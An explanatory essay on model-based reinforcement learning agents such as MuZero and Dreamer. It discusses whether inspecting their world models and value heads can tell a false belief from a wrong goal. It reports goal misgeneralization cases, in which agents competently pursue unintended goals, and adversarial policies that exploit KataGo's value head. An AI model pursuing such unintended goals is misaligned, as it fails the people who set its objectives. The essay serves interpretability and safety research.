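# Reading the World Model and the Value Head Separately in Model-Based Agents

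## Model-based agents and the case for reading their parts separately

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment responds, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do, and uses those predictions to plan or practise. One learned part predicts how the environment will change, and other parts predict reward.

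This division suggests a way to diagnose failures. When a person does something foolish, we usually suppose that they either had the facts wrong or wanted the wrong thing. If an agent stores its predictions about the world in one part of a neural network and those about reward in another, an engineer could perhaps inspect both parts to find out which explanation applies. Whether that works depends on how training shapes what each part contains.

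### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) introduces the standard vocabulary with a tiny world of five squares in a column. The agent starts in one of the three middle squares and can move up or down. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The state here is the square the agent occupies. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The discount, written $\gamma$ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$:

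$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

With a discount of 0.9 and a policy of always moving down, the three middle squares have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, from top to bottom. With a discount of 0, only the square next to the goal has any value. With a discount of 1, moving up and moving down from the centre square have equal value, because the agent can always turn round and collect the same reward later. Value differs from reward, since the first step down from the highest of the three squares earns nothing even though that square has a value of 0.81. Value also depends on the policy, and the centre square's value drops from 0.9 to about 0.38 if the agent picks its direction at random.

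The best action in a state is the one that maximises immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{p(s'|s,a)}\big[V^*(s')\big]\Big]$$

That formula contains the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, the reward $R$ and the value $V^*$, and a model-based agent learns an approximation of each. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The reward head predicts the reward at a single step, and the value head (often called the critic) predicts the discounted sum of future rewards. Most such agents also have a policy head, which outputs probabilities over actions.

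An agent in a video game or a robot receives observations, such as screen images, rather than the state itself, and encodes them in a vector of numbers called the latent state. The world model makes its predictions over latent states, and applying it repeatedly, without acting in the environment, produces a rollout. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses for rollouts. Decision-time planning uses them to choose the next action, while background planning uses them to train a policy that can then act without them. MuZero uses rollouts for both, and Dreamer uses them only for training.

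### MuZero

DeepMind built MuZero to play games without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that did have the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. It consists of three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

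The representation function $h$ turns past observations into a latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward, so in MuZero the world model and the reward head share a function. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns action probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, so the policy head and the value head also share a function.

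MuZero chooses a move by running a tree search, with 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. The root of the tree is the current latent state, and each branch is an action. For each branch, the program stores a visit count $N$, a running average value $Q$, the policy head's probability $P$, and the reward and next latent state that the dynamics function predicted. A simulation has three stages.

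In the selection stage the search walks down the tree, at each node taking the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s)$ counts the visits to all the actions at that node together.

The left-hand term favours actions that have looked good so far. The right-hand term favours actions that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. The weight $c$ grows with the logarithm of the visits, but with the published settings it stays close to 1.25 throughout a search. Before applying the formula, MuZero rescales the $Q$ values to run from 0 to 1 within the current tree, so the choice depends on their relative rather than absolute size.

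When the walk reaches an action that the search has not yet tried, expansion begins. The dynamics function predicts a reward and a new latent state, the prediction function supplies a value and action probabilities for it, and the new state joins the tree. In the backup stage the search passes the result up the path. For a path of length $l$, the estimate that reaches the node at depth $k$ is

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma\, r^{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k-1}\, r^{l} + \gamma^{l-k}\, v^{l}$$

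which is the predicted rewards along the way plus the discounted output of the value head at the end. Take the column of squares again. A rollout of two downward moves from the highest middle square ends beside the goal. The predicted rewards are 0 and 0, the value head gives 1, and the estimate is $0 + 0.9\cdot 0 + 0.81\cdot 1 = 0.81$. Each estimate updates the average $Q$ on the branches it passed through. At the end MuZero draws its move with probabilities based on how often the search visited each action at the root.

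Training adjusts all three functions together. The program samples a stretch of past play, encodes the starting point, unrolls the dynamics function for five steps along the actions actually taken, and compares its predictions with three targets:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[L_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u^k) + L_{\text{value}}(v^k, z^k) + L_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}^k, \pi^k)\Big] + \beta\,\|\theta\|^2$$

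The reward target $u$ is the observed reward. The policy target $\pi$ is the distribution of visits from the tree search, so the policy head learns to imitate the search. The value target $z$ is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the sum of discounted rewards over the next several steps plus the search's value estimate at the end of those steps. The last term discourages large network weights $\theta$.

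No term in that loss compares a predicted latent state with anything. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero does not have to be able to reconstruct the board from the latent state, and the dynamics function may follow whatever internal rules yield good predictions of reward, value and policy. Google DeepMind (2020) defended the choice in a public account by saying that it is more useful to know that an umbrella keeps you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops.

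### Dreamer

Dreamer tries to reconstruct its input images, including details such as raindrops. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation of the algorithm, which handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples.

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. A recurrent network computes the first, a running memory $h_t$, from the previous latent state and the previous action. An encoder samples the second, a set of discrete variables $z_t$, based on the memory and the current input $x_t$. A dynamics predictor also predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone, so Dreamer can simulate future steps without observations by using the predicted variables in place of the encoded ones. Three other networks take the full latent state as input. A decoder reconstructs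 $x_t$, the reward head predicts the reward, and a third network predicts whether the episode will continue.

The training loss has three components. The prediction loss penalises errors in the reconstructed input, the reward and the continuation signal. The dynamics loss measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictor's distribution over $z_t$ and the encoder's, and trains the predictor to match the encoder. The representation loss uses the same divergence, at a tenth of the weight, to train the encoder to make $z_t$ easier to predict. An encoder could make $z_t$ trivially easy to predict by discarding all information about the input, so Hafner and colleagues switch off the dynamics and representation losses when the divergence is small, leaving only the prediction loss active.

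The decoder matters for interpreting the agent because it requires the latent state to carry enough information to reconstruct the scene, including details that are irrelevant to reward. It also turns rollouts into images that a person can watch. Given five frames of a maze or a four-legged robot and the list of upcoming actions, Dreamer produces 45 further frames.

The value head and the policy head learn from rollouts. Starting from latent states encoded from past experience, the policy head picks actions and the world model predicts what follows, over a horizon of 16 steps. The value head learns to predict a return, $G_t$. The calculation starts at the last step of the rollout, where the return is set to the value head's own output, and works backwards:

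$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\,\big[v_t + \lambda\,(G_{t+1} - v_t)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the predicted reward and continuation signal, $v_t$ is the value head's output, and $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on predicted rewards rather than predicted values. The discount is 0.997. An additional, smaller loss trains the value head on recorded experience. Training makes the policy head more likely to choose actions whose return exceeded the value head's prediction and less likely to choose the others, with a small bonus for unpredictable action choices to keep it exploring.

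When Dreamer acts in the real environment, it samples from the policy head and does no lookahead. At that point the world model only supplies the latent state that the policy head takes as input, and the rest of its contribution comes during training.

### Two ways to fail in a new setting

No training set covers everything an agent will meet, and agents that did well in training can fail when conditions change. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) informally distinguishes two kinds of failure. In capability misgeneralization, the agent acts incompetently in the new setting, while in goal misgeneralization it still acts competently but pursues an unintended goal.

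The same agent can show both kinds of failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world with obstacles. During training, it learned to follow a scripted bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a plain capability failure. When they swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though they were visible in its observations.

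Goal misgeneralization can be defined more precisely in two ways. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give one definition that compares how well two hypotheses explain the path $\tau$ that the agent took. The agent hypothesis is that the path came from something optimising a reward function, and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ averages the probability of the path over many candidate reward functions. The device hypothesis is that a fixed, unoptimised rule produced the path, and $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ averages the probability over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average.

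Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. A path that led competently to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, so the agent hypothesis fit much better. For a path from a policy that had memorised one route and then got lost, the values were 72 and 69, so the device hypothesis fit slightly better. They concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down.

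Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning a little further tuning would get it to perform well. Otherwise, they count the case as a capability failure.

Both definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that theirs does not require the system to represent a goal internally. The definitions can therefore be applied to any system, but they give an engineer limited information. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that the two failures are often hard to tell apart in practice, since pursuing the wrong goal can itself make a system look incompetent. The review also notes that the known examples establish goal misgeneralization only in the behavioural sense. The obvious next step is to look inside the agent.

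### The argument for reading the parts separately

Ngo and colleagues use a model-based agent to explain why the distinction between capability and goal misgeneralization matters. Suppose the agent plans with a learned transition model $p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ and scores its plans with a learned reward model $p(r_t|s_t)$. A better transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

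The column of squares is a simple example of the effect. Suppose the reward head wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for entering the top square and 0 for the bottom, and the world model predicts the same outcome for up and down. The planner cannot distinguish the two directions, so the agent moves at random from the centre and reaches the bottom square half the time. If we correct the world model but not the reward head, the agent goes to the top every time, and its average undiscounted reward falls from one half to zero.

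Ngo and colleagues cite PlaNet, an earlier agent by Hafner and co-workers, as a real system of this type. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts the trajectory each would produce, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the best candidates. Ngo and colleagues would extend the analysis to agents that score plans with a learned value function. They would count PlaNet's reward model as representing goals only where it had learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, and they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

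Langosco and colleagues write more directly that, in reinforcement learning, capabilities and goals can be distinguished formally, and roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function. "Roughly" is an important qualification here. Their own agents had no separate world model to inspect.

Neither paper proposes to diagnose a failed agent by reading its parts. That is a further step, though a natural one, and it needs four premises:

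1. The world model holds the agent's beliefs, and the reward head or the value head holds its desires.
2. An observer can read the contents of these parts.
3. An observer can interpret each part without consulting the other.
4. The parts, read in this way, determine what the agent does.

The architectures partly support each of these, but each already has a visible weakness. The training targets seem to justify talk of beliefs and desires, since the world model learns what follows from an action and Google DeepMind describes MuZero's value as "how good is the current position?" Yet nothing ties MuZero's latent states to real states of the game, and the "or" in the opening premise leaves open a choice between two quantities that differed even in a column of five squares. Dreamer comes with a decoder for reading the contents, but MuZero does not, so an observer would have to train a probe,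 a small separate model that tries to recover a known fact, such as the position of an object, from the latent state.

The premise that the parts are independent is doubtful, even though diagrams show them in separate boxes, because every head takes the latent state as its input and, in both agents, reward prediction helps to shape that state. The premise about behaviour fits MuZero's tree search fairly well, since the search uses the world model, the reward head and the value head on every move. It fits Dreamer less well, because Dreamer's actions are chosen by the policy head, which the argument leaves out.

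### A coin beside a wall

The recurring example in this debate comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to the end wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was not at fault because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

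Suppose a model-based agent has the same training and makes the same mistake. The coin now sits on a ledge halfway along, the end wall is bare, and the agent runs to the wall. An engineer who accepts all four premises would make two checks. To check the agent's beliefs, the engineer encodes the opening screen, rolls the world model forward along the agent's route, and decodes the last latent state to see what the agent predicts at the wall. To check its desires, the engineer encodes some screens with a coin far from any wall and others with a bare wall, then compares the reward head's predictions for touching the coin and touching the wall. The results combine as follows.

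| | Reward head responds to coins | Reward head responds to walls |
|---|---|---|
| **Rollout shows a coin at the wall** | False belief | False belief and wrong goal |
| **Rollout shows a bare wall** | Behaviour unexplained | Wrong goal |

If the agent's problem is a false belief, it pursues coins and expects to find one at the end of the level. The remedy would be to train the world model on levels with coins in other places. But this diagnosis holds only if the rollouts omit the coin on the ledge as well as predict a nonexistent one at the wall. A coin is worth 10 points in this game. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, a coin 20 steps away is worth about 9.4 and one 40 steps away about 8.9, so a planner that predicted both coins would take the nearer one.

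A verdict of wrong goal means that the agent correctly predicts the bare wall and heads for it anyway. Better predictions would not help and, by Ngo and colleagues' argument, might only make the agent reach the wall more reliably. The reward head is the part to retrain.

Both agents run competently to the wall and miss the coin, so the test that Langosco and colleagues propose would classify both as goal misgeneralization, including the one whose only fault is a mistaken prediction. The main reason to read the parts separately is that doing so might distinguish agents that behave identically on these levels.

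In the lower left cell, the agent goes to the wall even though it predicts that the wall is bare and its reward head responds only to coins. Something outside the two inspected parts must be driving this behavior. In Dreamer, the natural candidate is the policy head, which learned on levels where running right always earned reward.

The engineer may also be unable to fill in the table. In the training levels the wall predicts the reward exactly as well as the coin does, so an agent trained like MuZero can satisfy all three of its losses, and still run to the wall, with a latent state that does not encode the coin. A probe trained to find the coin would then do no better than chance, whether the coin was at the wall, on the ledge or absent, though a probe that was too weak could give the same result. If the information really is missing, a rollout cannot show whether there is a coin at the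 wall. The check on the reward head also fails, because screens with and without a coin produce the same latent state.

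## Predicted reward, predicted value and desire

The argument's opening premise allows desire to be located in either the reward head or the value head. The choice matters because the two heads can rank the same situations in opposite orders, so an engineer's conclusion about which situation the agent prefers can depend on which head they read. Suppose an agent receives, at every step, a reward equal to its height above the ground in metres. At the top of a slide, it is 5 metres up now and on the ground from the next step onwards. On a low platform, it stays 1 metre up. An accurate reward head gives 5 for the slide and 1 for the platform. With a discount of 0.9, an accurate value head gives 5 for the slide and $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ for the platform.

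### Direction of fit

Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes the standard illustration, which Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record might contain exactly the same words. But if the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

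Mark Platts restated the idea for mental states in 1979, without endorsing it. According to this idea, falsity is "a decisive failing in a belief" (quoted in Archer, *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*), and a false belief ought to change to fit the world. An unsatisfied desire is not at fault, and the world should change to fit it. Michael Smith (1994) replaced the "should" with a claim about cause and effect. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire for it tends to survive and to dispose the person to bring it about. Smith's version is the easiest to apply to a neural network because it concerns only what a state does.

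Sobel and Copp think the test misclassifies ordinary cases. A driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road goes on believing the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win until it starts losing, so her desire gives way to the facts as a belief is supposed to. They also see a dilemma in the word "perception". If it means a perception that the person accepts as accurate, the test relies on the notion of belief it was meant to explain. If it doesn't, the driver's belief is a counterexample.

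The dilemma is less serious for a trained network because the learning algorithm specifies which signals change which weights, so nobody has to decide whether the network accepts those signals. The case of the fair-weather fan is harder to dismiss because the reward head resembles her.

### The reward head as a record and as a list

During training, the reward head works like the detective's record. If it predicts a reward of 10 for touching a wall and the environment gives a reward of 0, training lowers the prediction. By Smith's test, its prediction counts as a belief about reward.

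During planning, predicted reward guides action, as a shopping list does. MuZero's search adds up predicted rewards along each path, and the agent acts to reach the states that score well. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that many simple representations in animals have both directions of fit. A bee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees to it.

Planning uses the world model too, so a role in planning can't be enough to make something a desire. The column of five squares, where only the bottom square gives reward, shows how the world model's role differs from the reward head's. One agent has an accurate world model, but its reward head swaps the top and bottom squares. Another has an accurate reward head, but its world model swaps the effects of "up" and "down". Both start in the centre, climb to the top and get no reward. The agent with the faulty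 reward head predicts every square on its route correctly and is wrong only about the reward at the end. The agent with the faulty world model was trying to reach the bottom, and its prediction is wrong at the first step. Training would correct either fault, but only the reward head determines which square the planner aims for.

We can still describe the faulty reward head as a false belief that the top square gives reward. Which description is better depends on what we count as the agent. The whole program, including its training algorithm, adjusts itself to get more reward, and for that system the reward head stores information about where reward comes from. A planner with fixed weights has no access to the reward beyond the head's output, so it pursues whatever the head scores highly. An engineer examining a deployed agent is usually examining the fixed planner, so "wrong goal" is a fair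 name for a reward head that responds to walls instead of coins.

Archer's own analysis counts against even this. Archer separates direction of fit from the conditions under which a state should change, because assumptions and fantasies represent things as being so but need no correction when they are false. Direction of fit depends instead on the kind of inference a state supports. "The office door is shut" can be a premise for a conclusion about where Professor Smith is, but "Shut the office door!" can't. Predicted rewards pass this test for belief even inside the planner, because the planner adds them together to reach a conclusion about the total. The only imperative in the system is the rule that favours actions with higher totals.

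That may be philosophically correct, but it doesn't help much with diagnosis. Programmers wrote the rule, and it is the same in an agent that chases coins and one that runs to walls, so it can't by itself explain why the two behave differently. The reward head differs between them and sets the planner's target, so it is reasonable to call it a desire, as long as the word refers to that role.

### Two unknowns in one number

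The value head has a weaker claim, because its output combines what the agent is after with how likely the agent is to get it. Take an agent whose only prospect is a single prize. Ignoring delay, the value of its position is

$$V = p \times w$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting the prize and $w$ is the prize's worth. A 0.9 chance of a prize worth 10 gives a value of 9. Suppose that the engineer later reads 4.5. The chance may have fallen to 0.45 while the prize kept its worth, which would be a change in the agent's beliefs. Or the chance may still be 0.9 and the prize may now be worth 5, which looks more like a change in its desires. The number is the same in both cases.

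With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, moving the prize about 231 steps further away also halves the value. A change in the policy head that makes the agent go for the prize only half the time has the same effect.

Taking more readings from the value head can show how the chances of getting a prize compare, but not exactly what the prize is worth. Suppose the same prize lies behind three doors, and the value head gives 9, 4.5 and 1.8 for standing in front of them. If the prize's worth is constant and delay plays no part, the chance of getting it is twice as high at the first door as at the second, and five times as high as at the third. But a prize worth 10 with chances of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18 fits these readings, and so does a prize worth 20 with half those chances. Multiplying the worth by any factor and dividing all the chances by it leaves every reading unchanged. The only firm conclusion about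 the prize's worth is that it is at least 9, since no chance can exceed 1.

The engineer could resolve this by checking the reward head. If it still predicts 10 for taking the prize, the fall in predicted value from 9 to 4.5 probably reflects a lower chance of getting the prize. But the engineer is then relying on another part of the agent to interpret the value head.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, loosely links reward to what an agent values for its own sake, and the predicted value of an action to what the agent values as a means. Ordering an ice cream has a high predicted value but almost no immediate reward, since the pleasure comes later. A desire for a means depends on beliefs, so someone who learns that the shop has run out no longer wants to order. If the value head holds desires at all, most of them depend on beliefs in this way.

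Aronowitz also argues that what people care about lies partly in how they divide the world into options, and not only in reward and value. In one of her examples, Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds, but when he buys windows he compares only single and double glazing. He knows that a visible coating would protect birds far better, but he never uses this knowledge to frame the choice. On the usual view, he values birds fully and has described his options badly. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent if he does this consistently.

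If the same held for MuZero or Dreamer, some of the agent's desires would be in the latent state, outside both heads. But Aronowitz makes an exception for agents whose designers fix the reward and then choose the division of states that best serves it. She accepts that this division merely reflects the reward. Human divisions also come from language, from culture and from values that the person has since given up. A network trained from scratch on one reward is closer to the designed agent, but one that keeps an old latent state after its reward changes may be closer to the human case.

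### Byrnes's account and two replies

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the value function a larger role. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he uses "desire" for everything that leads an agent to choose one available action over another. He means a component of the agent's algorithm, not a pattern in its behaviour.

Byrnes imagines an agent that starts with no desires and a demon, representing the learning algorithm, that edits them. The demon compares how much the agent desired an outcome with the reward that arrived. If the agent had 10 points of desire for something that brought a reward of −5, the demon reduces the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows crude rules, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. Together, the agent and the demon form a system that maximises reward. The agent by itself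 acts on its current desires, which need not include a desire for reward.

On this account, desires attach to concepts in the world model. The agent can desire a coin only if its world model has a concept that represents coins. The concepts it learns are unlabeled. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay that Byrnes cites, makes the related claim that people's values concern hidden variables in their models of the world rather than anything they observe directly.

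The account might also explain how an agent comes to pursue the wall in CoinRun. The demon acts only when reward differs from prediction, so Byrnes infers that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit. In his example, a child who has learned to desire candy later finds out that certain brain signals predict the same pleasure, but doesn't come to desire the signals. Likewise, if an agent first connects reward with the end wall, and the coin always lies beside it, no later prediction error will shift the credit to the coin.

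Byrnes keeps the reward head as well as the value head, and notes that MuZero benefits from having both. Suppose the value falls from 10 to 0 in one step of a rollout. If the reward head predicts 10 for that step, the agent has collected the reward it expected. If it predicts 0, the two value estimates are inconsistent.

A critic replied to Byrnes that this gives the value function too much independence. Once the reward function and the dynamics are fixed, the correct value function is the solution to the planning problem they define, so it can't contain a further preference. Someone who knows how the slide works and agrees that only height counts can calculate that the platform is better, and a value head that ranked the slide higher would be wrong.

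Byrnes agreed that he had been careless in moving between reward and value, but maintained that the learned value function serves as a utility function, though a messy one, because the agent uses it to decide which rollouts are good. The two positions are compatible, since the critic describes what a value head should output and Byrnes describes how the agent uses that output, whether or not it is correct. When the value head is wrong, however, the error is part of what the agent desires under Byrnes's definition, but a mistake about the consequences of the agent's situation under the critic's.

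Another critic treated value as a hidden variable in the agent's model of its reward. Such a model could include causes of reward other than real value, such as heroin, which produces a strong reward signal without being good. Byrnes asked how the agent would come to connect that variable, rather than any other, to its decisions. He added that a person's model of their own values is not the values themselves, just as a mental image of an arm is not an arm.

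Neither MuZero nor Dreamer has a labelled variable of this sort. Their reward heads predict the reward signal itself, so an agent that encountered the equivalent of heroin would learn to predict high reward for it. If training did produce a separate internal estimate of value, reading the reward head's output would not reveal it.

### A Go program that misjudges its own stones

Go helps us decide what kind of error a wrong value head makes, because the game removes most of the unknowns. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays by tree search in the style of AlphaZero. Its programmers gave it the rules, so it has no learned world model that could be mistaken. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that its value head is trained to predict whether the program will win a game against itself. A win always counts the same, which fixes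 $w$, so the head's output is an estimate of $p$.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights, and it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, yet most amateurs can beat the adversary. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

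A program that searches with the correct rules and still allows such a capture must be misjudging the positions that lead to it. The policy head may be partly responsible, since it influences which moves the search examines. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that the program learned through self-play to judge the safety of groups of stones in a way that fails when a group forms a ring.

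KataGo seems to lose the ring because of a false belief rather than a wrong goal. A wrong goal would be something that usually accompanied winning in self-play, like the wall that the CoinRun agents pursued. But the CoinRun agents reached their wall, and it is hard to name anything that KataGo gains by losing the ring. If its goal were to keep large connected groups, it should protect this one. With more search, the adversary's win rate also falls, from 97% when KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move to 72% when it examines ten million. This is consistent with the value head being wrong about the outcome and deeper search sometimes exposing the error.

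The value head is trained to predict the results of KataGo playing itself, and it may be doing so correctly here. If a copy of KataGo playing as the adversary would also overlook the capture, then the ring is safe in self-play, and the prediction is true of the games it was trained on. Applying that prediction to an opponent who plays differently would still be a factual mistake, because it would be wrong about how that opponent plays.

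Attempts to repair the program suggest that self-play can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo for nine rounds in which 18% of its games were against the latest adversary, so its value head learned from defeats by opponents that capture rings. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, then beat it 81% of the time at 512 positions per move, using another form of the ring attack. Ring attacks also beat a Go program that the researchers trained using a vision transformer, a different type of network.

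Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. This resembles the case of Hamza and his windows, in that the program seems to lack a distinction, but a missing distinction can produce a false belief. Suppose a value head treats rings and ordinary groups alike, and the player with such a group wins 99 of every 100 training games. The head will output 0.99 for all of them, including a ring that is about to be captured, so it will be accurate on average but badly wrong about that position. There is also little reason to follow Aronowitz and find a hidden value in the omission, since the network learned its distinctions by training to win.

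Giving the network information about the rules doesn't prevent such errors. Tseng and colleagues found an attack that involves no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, even though the network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

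A false belief about who will win therefore explains the Go failures better than any alternative so far, and that belief is in the value head. An engineer who assigned all of KataGo's beliefs to its model of the game and all of its desires to its value head would find no false beliefs and wrongly conclude that its goal was at fault. The engineer would then naturally try to change the objective, even though KataGo was already trying to win.

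## Reading what the world model predicts

Unlike KataGo, MuZero and Dreamer have a learned world model to inspect. The argument's second premise is that an observer can read what that model contains. An engineer who wants to know what an agent expects to find at the end of a CoinRun level has to start from a long vector of unlabeled numbers.

Researchers have three main ways to interpret such a vector. They can decode it into an image, train a probe to recover a particular fact from it, or change it and observe how the model's predictions change. All three work to some extent, but the recurring difficulty is that a latent state can contain a fact that affects neither the model's predictions nor the agent's actions.

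### Decoding latent states into images

Dreamer comes with a decoder. For agents that lack one, researchers can add it either after training or during it.

Adding a decoder after training leaves the agent unchanged. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes such a decoder for LeWorldModel, a world model that learns without reconstructing images. The researchers froze the model and trained only the decoder. Images decoded from predicted latent states scored 0.98 on a measure of similarity to the real images, where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that a complete loss of visual information was unlikely to explain the agent's failures.

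Adding the decoder during training changes what the agent learns. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, did this with MuZero, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The decoder term penalises differences between decoded and real observations at the current step and at the five steps of the training rollout. The consistency term, which they used only for the Atari games, pulls each predicted latent state towards the one MuZero encodes from the real observation at that step. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, three Atari games and Gomoku, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. They also trained agents without the decoder to find out whether it affected playing strength.

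| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go (Elo rating) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (average score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (average score) | 4529 | 3733 |
| Pong (average score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A rating of 1089 against 1000 corresponds to winning about 62% of games. This difference probably overstates the decoder's benefit, because eight versions of the Go agent with different loss weights had ratings between 919 and 1131, with no clear trend. The decoder seems to make little difference to playing strength.

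Agents that play equally well may have different latent states. The decoder term rewards MuZero for keeping visual details that it might otherwise discard. These experiments therefore show what a MuZero agent can represent while playing well, but the original MuZero may not have represented the same things.

When Guei and colleagues decoded latent states from recent games, the stones in Go and Gomoku were in the right places. Most outlines in the Atari games were right too, but the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurred and the ball in Breakout was missing. Results were worse for positions from the beginning of training, which the final agent no longer encountered.

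The decoded image leaves out the ball, but an average score of 359 is hard to reconcile with MuZero having lost track of it. More likely, the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the decoder's loss. An object's absence from a decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the latent state omits it.

Predictions became less accurate as rollouts grew longer. In the board games, decoded positions were clear after a few steps and blurred by step 20, though they still followed the general course of the game. In the Atari games, predictions stayed close to the real sequence for about five steps, which is as far as MuZero unrolls the dynamics function in training. Beyond that, paddles, balls and ghosts blurred or moved to the wrong places. A CoinRun agent may need several dozen steps to reach the wall, so the engineer's check in the earlier example would depend on the least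 reliable part of the rollout.

### Impossible positions in the search tree

Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions in one of MuZero's search trees for Gomoku. The decoded boards were clear for positions that could occur in a real game, but blurred where the search had explored moves onto occupied points or moves made after one side had won. Positions beyond the end of the game became more common as the game neared its end and as the search grew larger.

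In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the value head still favoured Black. To test whether this was typical, the researchers ran the dynamics function through each of 500 games, from the opening position to 100 steps past the end. The predicted values stayed close to the true result for about ten steps past the end.

These latent states still encoded the result of the game, even though the boards decoded from them were blurred. The decoder had learned only from real positions, so the blur may reflect the decoder's limits as much as MuZero's.

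False predictions can also matter less than they seem to, because the search averages many estimates. If a move has true value $\mu$ and the $j$-th estimate has error $\delta_j$, the average of $n$ estimates is

$$\bar{X} = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j$$

Suppose the true value is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Each estimate is wrong, but they average 0.5.

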